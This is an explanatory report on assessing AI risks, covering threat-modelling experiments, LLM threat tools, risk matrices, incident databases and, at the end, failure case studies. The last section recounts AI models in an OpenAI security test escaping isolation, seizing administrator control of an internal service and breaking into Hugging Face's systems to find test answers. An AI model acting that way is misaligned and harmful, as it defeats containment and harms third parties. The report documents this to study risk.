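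In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated an earlier comparison of the two variants. Their participants were 45 master's students in computer science, most of them new to threat modelling. Working in pairs, with one group of three, they analysed a home monitoring system that warns its owner of events such as smoke. Each team drew a data-flow diagram, listed threats and matched each threat to part of the diagram. The experimenters marked the lists against their own list of correct threats. The original experiment had 110 students in larger teams, with about four hours for the task instead of two.

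| Average per team | Original, per element | Original, per interaction | Replication, per element | Replication, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Correct threats an hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |

The per-element teams did slightly better in the original and the per-interaction teams did slightly better in the replication, but none of these differences in productivity or precision was statistically significant. Much of the per-interaction teams' lead in the replication comes from one team, which found ten correct threats in 55 minutes but also listed 30 incorrect ones. Without that team, the per-interaction average falls from 3.6 correct threats an hour to 2.8.

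Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning within 0.5 correct threats an hour and five percentage points of precision of each other. The results didn't show equivalence either, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the choice of variant matters. The original study found a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure.

Results differed far more between teams than between variants. Within each group, the number of correct threats ranged from none to ten. The 22 teams listed 123 correct threats and 230 incorrect ones, and one team made 63 of the errors. At least one team in each group listed many threat categories without explaining them, which the marking scheme counted as errors. Teams found repudiation and elevation of privilege threats least often. Students strongly agreed that the work was slow and tedious. Experienced analysts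 would probably do better, but many organisations that now need to assess an AI tool have none.

### Finding the threats that matter most

A long list can still omit the worst threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave seven experts from the car industry a more realistic task, analysing a phone app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Three used ordinary STRIDE, listing threats and then ranking them. The other four used an extended version, eSTRIDE. They first identified the important assets and the security properties that mattered most for each, then followed those assets through the diagram and skipped the parts that posed little risk. Both teams had three hours of training and up to six hours for the analysis.

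| | STRIDE team | eSTRIDE team |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, high priority | 4 | 8 |
| Correct, medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Correct, low priority | 6 | 4 |
| Too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |

The eSTRIDE team found all four of the STRIDE team's high-priority threats and four more. It found 2.6 correct threats an hour, against 3 for the STRIDE team, which finished about an hour early. The eSTRIDE team didn't find the high-priority threats any sooner.

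Many of the STRIDE team's entries were vague. One read, "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The eSTRIDE team's entry for the same threat specified what data an attacker could collect and do with it. The pharmacy's first draft of its dosage row had the same weakness as the STRIDE team's entry. However, thirteen of the fifteen vague threats were low priority, and the eSTRIDE team had considered eight of the fifteen and judged the attacks infeasible.

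The case study only weakly supports the pharmacy's decision to start from its assets, because just one team used each method. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may come from how each team's members worked together. The eSTRIDE team also had an extra member, a trainee, and one member of the STRIDE team arrived half an hour late for the second session. The result also depends on setting priorities correctly at the start. A team that ranks each threat by the damage from one event could skip small harms that happen every day, such as false refund claims.

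### Sorting real threats from false ones

Once a team has a list of possible threats, someone has to decide which are real. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a planned experiment on what helps people do this. It is a registered report, so Mbaka and Tuma committed to a design and an analysis before collecting the main data. They also ran a pilot with 41 master's students.

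Each student read about two common software tasks, updating a shared code repository and deploying a program on a cloud platform. For each task, the student saw ten threats, five real and five invented, and chose the ones that seemed realistic. In one invented threat, an outsider with no account submitted code to the repository, which the platform's protection rules would prevent. Students had a data-flow diagram, access to ChatGPT-3.5 for advice, both, or neither.

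| Extra material | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Invented threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct judgements, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. Random guessing would give an average score of 10, so students with both aids did barely better than chance. Students with only the language model recognised more real threats than students with no help, but they also accepted more invented ones, so their total was almost the same. The advice seems to have made them more willing to accept threats as real, but no better at telling real threats from invented ones. All 21 students who had the model accepted its first answer, and 19 of them had at most attended a few lectures on security.

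Mbaka's slides *Security Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment; A Deep Dive* (July 2025) present what appear to be the results of the completed experiment, under the title "Less is more". Some extra material was no better than none, and adding more did not help. Diagrams and language-model advice were equivalent. The slides give no figures, and Mbaka notes that most of this research programme relied on student participants.

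In *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 98 students in two countries to sort actual threats from fabricated ones. Students considered data-flow diagrams more useful when they were also given a sequence diagram, which shows the order of messages between components. But adding a data-flow diagram did not significantly affect how well they sorted the threats.

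These students received a finished list, so the experiments don't show whether drawing a diagram helps a team think of threats. The pharmacy's team noticed that couriers' notes enter the agent's prompt because it had to write down where each piece of text came from. ChatGPT-3.5 is also long out of date. A current model would probably give better advice, but that might make novices even less likely to question the first answer.

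### Threat models drafted by AI

Language models can also write the list of threats. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) compares ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. ThreMoLIA runs on GPT-5 and draws on STRIDE, ATLAS and the OWASP lists. Microsoft's tool derives threats from a diagram using a fixed STRIDE library. Both tools analysed two applications that contain deliberate flaws for security training, a cloud system with 7 flaws and a banking application with 63. The researchers withheld the list of flaws until the scoring, when an expert decided whether any threat in a tool's output described each flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

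ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws and Microsoft's tool covered 39. The bank has an AI customer-support assistant, much like the pharmacy's agent, and ThreMoLIA found all ten of its flaws while Microsoft's tool found none. ThreMoLIA also covered more of the bank's 53 conventional flaws, 48 against 35 for Microsoft's tool.

The 65 overstates ThreMoLIA's like-for-like advantage on the bank, because Adamov and colleagues combined the results of two configurations that used extra project documents. With only the diagram and a description, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the bank's flaws, still 11 more than Microsoft's tool. Combining the configurations helped because each found flaws that the other missed. Two human teams might gain in the same way by working separately and merging their lists.

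Adamov and colleagues didn't count false positives. They argue that a threat with no matching flaw can still be valid, because a system has no fixed number of possible threats. ThreMoLIA also uses a language model to remove invented threats before it reports. But a tool that produced thousands of threats could score close to 100% by this measure. GPT-5's training data might also have included the two training applications. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, although a model could still recognise their designs.

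*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) had less favourable results. For two systems that identify people by biometric features such as fingerprints, it compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with lists from human novices and experts. The tools' threats resembled the human ones to some degree, but the tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had identified. The choice of prompting method affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Another AI model matched the threats by how similar their sentences were in meaning, so it may have missed some matches where the same threat was worded differently.

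The tests use different standards, which may explain much of the disagreement. Training applications contain flaws meant for learners to find, many of them standard, whereas an expert analysing a biometric system can find threats that depend on the details of its design. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a similar gap after testing three models (o1, o3 and Sonnet) on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models quickly produced plausible threats, including some missing from the reference list, but with less depth and reliability than experts.

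Language models are also unreliable at smaller tasks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models, in 52 configurations, on sorting threats against mobile networks into the correct STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. Researchers now have more material for these tests, including *ACSE-Eval* (2025), which pairs 100 cloud system designs with threat models written by experts.

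When a drafting tool produces false threats, someone else has to check them. Suppose a tool gives the pharmacy 100 threats, 30 of them real, and the person checking them behaves like the students in the 2024 pilot.

| Checker's behaviour | Real threats kept | False threats kept |
|---|---|---|
| Like students with no extra material | 22 | 22 |
| Like students with a language model's advice | 28 | 33 |

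The pharmacy would enter more false threats than real ones in its register if an AI system both drafted the list and advised the person checking it. The 30% is invented, and an experienced reviewer should do better. Still, the calculation shows why the number of false threats matters as much as coverage.

The wording of a threat affects how easy it is to check. In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and Raciti propose that a useful description should identify the design flaw, suggest a remedy, explain why the threat matters, and fit the particular system. Their workshop slides do not establish which prompts produce such descriptions. The same criteria apply to threats written by people, and the car-industry experts' vague entries would not meet them.

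### When practitioners treat risk forms as paperwork

The volunteers in these experiments had agreed to look for risks, but the people who build AI systems in companies often have other priorities. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied one technology organisation in 2023 that was trying to introduce responsible AI (RAI) practices. They observed governance meetings, project meetings and working sessions, interviewed staff, and took more than 50 pages of notes over about 22 hours.

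The organisation already had templates, workflows and training, but most data scientists ignored them. One completed only the data sources section of a design template, because she needed it for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another said she would use the risk templates only if someone made her. One team filled in its templates after the work was done, solely to show clients that it had complied. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up only once, in passing.

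Nahar and colleagues studied one organisation and had to rely on notes because they could not record. However, their examples are specific, and they cite other studies that found the same attitude. A template completed after the design is settled can't change the design. The pharmacy's register could fail in the same way if the head of finance signed off the refund row every quarter without looking at the refund ledger.

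Several tools are meant to make harms more vivid to such people. Farsight (2024) runs inside the software that people use to write prompts for an AI application. It retrieves news reports of incidents that resemble what the user is building and suggests who might use the application and whom it could harm. Nahar and colleagues suspect that such tools work best for people who already care. Motivated people are more likely to volunteer for evaluations, and earlier studies did not control for motivation.

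They therefore designed "sticky stories" for people without that motivation. A system built on language models writes a short story about the user's own product, meant to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant. In one story, a company uses AI to schedule lift repairs. The AI learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift, which one disabled employee depends on, and keeps postponing its maintenance until the lift breaks down with him inside.

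Nahar and colleagues tested the sticky stories, which a language model had written, in two stages. In the first, people and language models rated them against stories generated from a simple prompt. They rated 99% of the sticky stories as severe, compared with 68% of the others, and 78% as surprising, compared with 35%. In the second, 29 practitioners, most of whom were not already advocates of responsible AI, read either sticky stories or the others and then looked for harms in a machine-learning system. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long on the task and added five times as many new categories of harm and 3.5 times as many subcategories.

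These effects are large, though a ratio can be large because the comparison group did very little. The study measured attention and variety, and counted a far-fetched harm the same as a likely one if each belonged to a new category. Stories chosen for severity and surprise might also lead people to overlook dull, frequent harms, such as an agent that gives slightly worse answers in Polish.

Nahar and colleagues found that headlines about biased hiring tools and crashing cars no longer moved practitioners in less critical fields, who saw them as bad but irrelevant to their own work. In the dispute over everyday uses and catastrophes, this supports starting from a particular use. But the stories used in the study were also meant to be severe, so the study isn't evidence that practitioners respond best to modest harms.

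### Matching products with past incidents

RiskLens, a more recent tool, uses real incidents instead of invented ones. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built it from 2,034 incidents in a public collection and 10,443 products listed on Product Hunt, a website where companies announce new software. A user describes a product, and RiskLens recommends the past incidents most relevant to it, along with a scenario of how something similar could happen and ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency.

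RiskLens's recommendations and their evaluation both depend on GPT-4o's judgement. GPT-4o classified every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. It then rated the relevance of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents, and Tang and colleagues trained a ranking model to predict those ratings from the shared features and the similarity of the texts. GPT-4o also compared RiskLens's recommendations for 50 new products with those of a method that uses only text similarity. In this blind test, it preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%).

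For an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended an incident in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. The simpler method recommended one in which a voice assistant suggested a dangerous physical challenge. For a digital wallet, RiskLens found an incident in which a chatbot company exposed users' private conversations, although that company was in a different business.

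The evaluation is circular, because a ranking model that learned GPT-4o's preferences should do well when GPT-4o is the judge. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. Even if GPT-4o had wrongly favoured RiskLens in every case where they disagreed, they would still have preferred RiskLens in about 72% of the comparisons. A real advantage is therefore likely, but the evidence for it is 50 pairs judged by the people who built the tool. RiskLens also won 85% of comparisons for 150 products from the following twenty months, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

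Tang and colleagues also tried RiskLens with 21 graduate students and researchers. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a chosen product's risks, used RiskLens and then revised the diagram. They rated their revised plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from RiskLens and how much from thinking about one product for an hour or more and then having a second attempt. People might also rate a plan more highly because they have just worked on it.

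The participants pointed out that the eight features omitted, among other things, vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and applicable laws. After Tang and colleagues added 13 features of this kind and retrained the ranking model, RiskLens won 91% of comparisons with the simpler method. The criteria for judging these comparisons also came from the participants' comments. However, a tool of this kind can only recommend what someone has already recorded.

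### Reading the scores

Identifying a risk is of little use if the manager who reads the register misunderstands its score. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, which mostly tested whether the design of a matrix affects how well people read it. The experiments used the five likelihood bands of the UK's National Risk Register, in which each band covers probabilities about five times those of the band below. Readers can easily miss this when the grid is numbered 1 to 5.

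For example, moving a flood from the fourth band (5% to 25%) to the third (1% to 5%) cuts its chance by about 12 percentage points, if we take the middle of each band. Moving it from the second band (0.2% to 1%) to the first (below 0.2%) cuts it by about half a point. Both moves cross one cell, but the first prevents about 24 times as many floods.

The first experiment had 1,426 participants, matched to the UK population by age and sex. The researchers randomly assigned them to a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two risks had fallen more. The second experiment added a matrix labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

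Matrices were not always better than text. The labels that increased fivefold at each step helped people understand the grid, and enlarging the cells helped somewhat less. Sutherland and colleagues also found signs that printing the meaning of each band along the axes, instead of in a separate key, may help. None of the designs changed people's preference for reducing a risk's impact over reducing its likelihood.

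The samples are much larger than those in the studies of threat modelling, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so these are some of the more dependable findings in the field. The participants were members of the public reading about a hypothetical "risk A" and "risk B", and professional risk managers may read a matrix differently. But training doesn't necessarily prevent misreading. In a survey that Sutherland and colleagues cite, only 56% of professional ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic scales on both axes, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs.

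The pharmacy can easily apply this by writing "1% to 10% a year" in its register instead of "2". This wouldn't remove the ranking errors that Cox identified, but it would show the reader how wide each band is.

### From longer lists to fewer harms

Methods and tools can help people list more risks, and sometimes more serious ones. None of these experiments followed a system into use to see whether fewer people were harmed. Listing a risk prevents harm only if someone believes the entry, pays for a control and keeps it working. This process can fail early, as it did when data scientists skipped the fairness section.

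For common harms, researchers can directly test whether a better way of identifying risks reduces the harm. Suppose 20 customers a year take a wrong dose at a typical online pharmacy, which is within the range the team estimated, and a better method would cut that by a fifth. Researchers could randomly assign pharmacies to the new method or their usual one and count wrong doses for a year. If the pharmacies differed only by chance, about 18 in each group would give an 80% probability of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. But real pharmacies have different customers and products, and if their underlying rates varied by about half the average, the trial would need about 100 in each group. That would be expensive but feasible, provided the researchers counted wrong doses the same way everywhere. Otherwise a better method could appear to increase wrong doses, because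 pharmacies that look harder for errors will find more of them.

Trials that measure rare harms directly need impractically large groups. To detect a halving of the pharmacy's 0.9% annual chance of leaking every customer's record, researchers would need to follow more than 5,000 pharmacies in each group for a year. They could not run such a trial at all for an AI-assisted attack that has never happened, so they would have to test intermediate steps, such as whether a team using the method finds a planted threat, whether the organisation then adopts a control, and whether the control holds when someone attacks it.

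## What incident records show about harm from AI in use

Researchers could count wrong doses at pharmacies that agreed to join a trial. For AI in general use, the nearest equivalent is incident records, which collect cases where an AI system reportedly harmed someone or nearly did. The argument for starting from everyday uses assumes that AI is already harming people and that organisations can measure much of the harm. Incident records support the first assumption much better than the second.

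### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Human editors decide whether it qualifies and combine all reports of one event into a single numbered entry. The database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* rates the records as higher in quality than automated ones, but notes that the editors work slowly and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases.

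The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses language models to sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day from a news service, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The models classify each news article separately, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

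The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope. Its full name, AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, covers public disputes as well as harms.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify entries from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk, severity and risk level under the EU's AI Act. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of classified incidents at 1,600. Because the tracker collects no cases of its own, a trend that appears in both the tracker and the database counts as only one piece of evidence.

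The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a check of these classifications in which two experts independently scored ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, which statisticians usually call "fair", on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Several language models matched the experts' final, agreed ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other, though that is a low standard. Ten incidents are too few to settle how reliable the tracker is, but the result shows that people who read the same reports can disagree about how bad an incident was.

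### How many incidents, and of what kind

Stanford HAI counts 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual figure stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, almost as many each month as the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that there was still no consensus on what counts as one as of July 2025.

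There is no full-year figure for 2026 yet, but the AI Incident Database is growing faster. Its editors added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, and, judging by the entry numbers, 109 more by the end of April. They added 148 from May to July and about 210 in the following three and a half months. Editors can add an entry years after the event, and one added in May concerns an arrest in 2021.

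The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September. The total includes warnings and plans as well as harm, and it can count one event more than once. On 1 December the monitor logged as hazards a plan to launch a data centre into orbit and a former OpenAI researcher's warning about a collapse in asset prices. It logged one cyberattack on Canadian government networks twice, once by itself and once in an entry that also covered an AI system breaking into a simulated network during a test.

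Atherton's roundup for the AI Incident Database gives the clearest recent breakdown by type of harm, covering entries from May to July 2026.

| Type of harm | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and other formal records | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual abuse with synthetic images | 12 |
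| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or delusion | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector power and civil rights | 8 |
| Jobs, pricing and profiling | 5 |

Just over half of the entries (76 of 148) fall into four groups that consist largely of fabricated media: scams, political influence, sexual images, and privacy and identity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, and finds that fraud's share grew every year from 2021 to 2025. The share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents involving malicious users have increased eightfold since 2022. Reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while harms from people's interactions with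 chatbots rose.

There is less information on severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, an older set of 99 entries coded by pairs of human annotators, lists 46 with negligible harm, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. The tracker's automatic ratings cover far more cases, and the number of incidents rated as causing moderate or severe harm of several kinds at once almost doubled from 2023 to 2024. Those ratings depend on news reports, which often leave out what happened to the victims later.

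### Misuse that developers see

Developers can see misuse that reporters can't, because it passes through their services. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that companies' security analyses show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools to help with cyber operations. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used its coding assistant.

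Some of this misuse also appears in the public databases. Atherton's summer 2026 entries include a phishing business that Google says used its Gemini model to build fake websites, and accounts linked to China that reportedly used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

These disclosures are good evidence that such misuse happens and of what it looks like, but much weaker evidence of how common it is. A developer finds only the misuse it looks for, so a company that hires more investigators will probably report more cases. It also chooses which cases to publish, and has more reason to publicise attacks it stopped than those it missed. It can't see what attackers do after they switch to a model that runs on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues similarly conclude that scams and non-consensual intimate images are well documented but lack systematic data on prevalence and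 severity.

Combining developers' data with the public record would help, but the two are hard to match. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. A victim of a deepfake scam on Facebook knows where the video appeared but rarely knows which tool made it.

### What the records miss

The editors can only record what someone has reported, and they find more where they look harder. In the May to July batch, 14 of the 25 political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton says that reports about its election led him to search the local press and work backwards. A similar search in a neighbouring country might turn up as many political deepfakes.

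Reporters also find some harms more easily than others. At least nine of the 19 errors in formal records involve court cases, where opposing lawyers check citations and judges publish their criticisms. Nobody routinely checks the answers a chatbot gives to a patient at home. The record could therefore contain more false citations than false medical advice even if the false advice were far more common.

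Incident records are even more likely to miss slow, widespread harms, because there may be no single event to report. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, only one incident scores above "negligible" for direct environmental damage. Simon Mylius, who helped build the tracker, told Booth that privacy problems, disinformation and the erosion of rights may look minor in any one incident but add up to significant harm. A job applicant whom a CV tool marks down for a career break usually never learns of it, so cannot report it to a journalist.

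Near misses rarely make the news either. If a pharmacist spots a wrong dose in the agent's reply before the customer takes the medicine, the mistake might appear in the pharmacy's log but not in a newspaper. Thompson's *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* lists what should count as a near miss as an open question. Affected organisations occasionally publish near misses themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did so in November 2026, after AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit flaws in Epoch AI's website.

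McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a written account of harm may become evidence in a lawsuit, so the firms that best understand their failures are the most reluctant to document them. He says many companies collect complaints and bug reports internally, and recommends that their lawyers help turn these into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make products safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders any data.

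The number of entries is also a poor measure of total harm. Two scams that used fake pictures of missing dogs account for two entries, while a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people accounts for one.

### Reports without a denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how risky a use is, because the number of people using the system is rarely known. If two health chatbots each had 40 reports of harm in a year, but one had a million users and the other ten million, the first would have ten times as many reports per user.

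| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 40 | 40 |
| Users | 1 million | 10 million |
| Reports per 100,000 users | 4 | 0.4 |
| Share of harms that anyone reports | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| Actual harms per 100,000 users | 40 | 40 |

Chatbot A could have ten times the reported rate of harm of chatbot B and be equally dangerous. This would happen if people were ten times as likely to report a harm from A, perhaps because it had been in the news. An assessor needs to know how many people use each chatbot and what share of harms is reported, but usually knows neither.

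Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the use of AI grew. Incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If the use of AI doubled over the same period, recorded incidents per use fell by about 22%. If use rose by a quarter, recorded incidents per use rose by about 24%.

The OECD compares the number of incidents with the amount of AI news, as a partial substitute for a measure of use. According to its monitor's website, incidents have fallen as a share of that news, although an OECD (2026) presentation in January described the rate as stable. Either result suggests that growing press interest explains much of the rise in the totals. But the amount of news doesn't measure use, and more stories about AI companies' share prices, for example, would lower the share of incidents even if AI were no safer.

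A survey avoids part of the problem because it starts from a known group of organisations. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, while the database's count rose by more than half. Among organisations with incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey covers only incidents that managers noticed and were willing to admit.

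### Using incident data in a register

Incident records are most useful for finding risks that a team hasn't thought of. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, explain that searching by the name of the model or supplier works badly, because a popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses and a relevant incident may involve a different model. They recommend comparing intended uses instead. In their method, a language model writes a short statement of what each system in the database was for, and software compares it with a similar statement for the organisation's own system. RiskLens matches products with incidents in a similar way. The generated statements may be wrong, so someone should read the original reports.

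The pharmacy's team would describe its agent as "answers customers' questions about orders and products, and issues small refunds". The team might find an entry from summer 2026 about a Meta customer-support chatbot that reportedly helped attackers take over Instagram accounts. The pharmacy's agent can't change login details, but a support worker who trusts its summaries could change them for an attacker. The team could add a row for a stranger using the agent to take over a customer's account.

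Fabricated media dominates the incident records, which suggests that criminals could use AI to imitate the pharmacy or its superintendent pharmacist and sell fake medicines. The team could not have found this risk on its data-flow diagram. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case of this kind, in which an altered video showed a Slovenian surgeon promoting a supposed cure for parasites. The pharmacy can't control the criminals' tools, but it can tell customers how to recognise its real messages and assign someone to report fakes.

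Estimating likelihood from the records takes more caution. Suppose the pharmacy has 500,000 customers and finds 40 reports a year of harmful dosage advice from comparable services. If those services have a million customers between them, the pharmacy should expect about 20 such reports a year, and if they have ten million, about two. Both figures leave out unreported harm. They are a useful check that the team's own estimate of 4 to 44 wrong doses a year is in roughly the right range, but they are too uncertain to replace it. The team should record in the register the source of each rate, the assumed number of users and the date of the search.

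Finding no matching incidents shouldn't lower a risk's rating by itself. Kornilova and colleagues warn that coverage favours events that attracted media or academic attention. Suppose a type of harm happens 50 times a year and each case has a 2% chance of reaching a database. The chance that none does in a given year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Under-reporting also weakens the rule of three. If a service with a million users had no recorded incidents in a year, and every incident would have come to light, an assessor could be 95% confident that the annual rate was below 3 per million. If only 2% come to light, the limit rises to 150 per million.

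### Mass-casualty events

Several incident records from summer 2026 contain allegations that people consulted ChatGPT before violent attacks, including a deadly mass shooting at Florida State University. These cases don't establish whether the chatbot made the attacks more likely or more harmful, since the attackers might have found the same information through a search engine.

The largest death toll in these entries comes from war. The AI Incident Database lists a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026 that reportedly involved an AI targeting system. An OECD entry from May, apparently about the same strike, refers to an AI target-recognition error and more than 160 civilian deaths. The OECD's software labelled that entry a hazard rather than an incident, despite the reported deaths, so a search limited to incidents would miss it. If the reports are right, AI has already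 contributed to a mass-casualty event, though not of a kind that frontier developers' frameworks mainly address.

Severity scales also may not distinguish the events that new laws single out. Thompson presents a five-level scale related to the tracker's, in which level 3, "substantial", covers anything from one death to 99. Laws in California and New York set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which falls in the middle of that level, so an event they could treat as a catastrophe could get the same rating as a single death.

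None of the ten groups in Atherton's roundup covers biological or chemical attacks. For the reasons already given, the absence of such attacks is weak evidence about how probable they are. It also doesn't show that precautions were unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The record would contain no such attacks whether the safeguards had worked or the danger had never been real.

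Experts expect far worse harm from AI than incident records show. Thompson reports that more than 270 surveyed experts judged each of 24 AI risks to have a greater than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, losses above $100bn or similarly vast intangible harm. If the 24 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 70%. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers imply a lower figure, but it still looks high beside a record made up mostly of scams and fake videos. The experts may be overestimating, or the record may be a poor guide to unprecedented events. Developers hold some of the evidence that could help decide between these explanations, such as how often users seek help with weapons and how much the models' answers would have helped them.

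## Three failures compared with the risks foreseen

Incident records describe what went wrong but seldom what the operator had expected to go wrong. Enough has been published about three failures from 2026 to compare the two. OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into another company's systems. Waymo's driverless taxis drove into closed freeway lanes. Eight American states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. For each, we can ask what use the operator planned for, which risks it had named beforehand, what happened, which assumption failed, and which risk register entry would have exposed that assumption. The companies themselves reported the escape and most of the freeway incidents, but no court has tested the states' allegations.

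### A security test that reached another company

OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that academic researchers built from real software flaws. OpenAI switches off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most a model can do. According to its technical report on the incident, it relied instead on isolating the models, which ran in closed environments without direct internet access and could install software only through a service inside OpenAI's own network.

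OpenAI already knew about the danger. Its Preparedness Framework lists cybersecurity among the sources of severe harm, and the company had helped run ExploitGym for a research paper published in May 2026. In that paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 120 of the tasks, as Willison reports in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The isolation was meant to prevent uncontrolled network activity and keep the models' actions visible, although OpenAI published that list of risks only after the incident.

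In July the models got out and, according to OpenAI (2026), broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. The models reached limited internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Its staff had seen several warnings before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
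|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent use the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume after two days of repairs |
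| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through a flaw that nobody knew about |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion, without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 19 to 20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect the intrusion with its own test |

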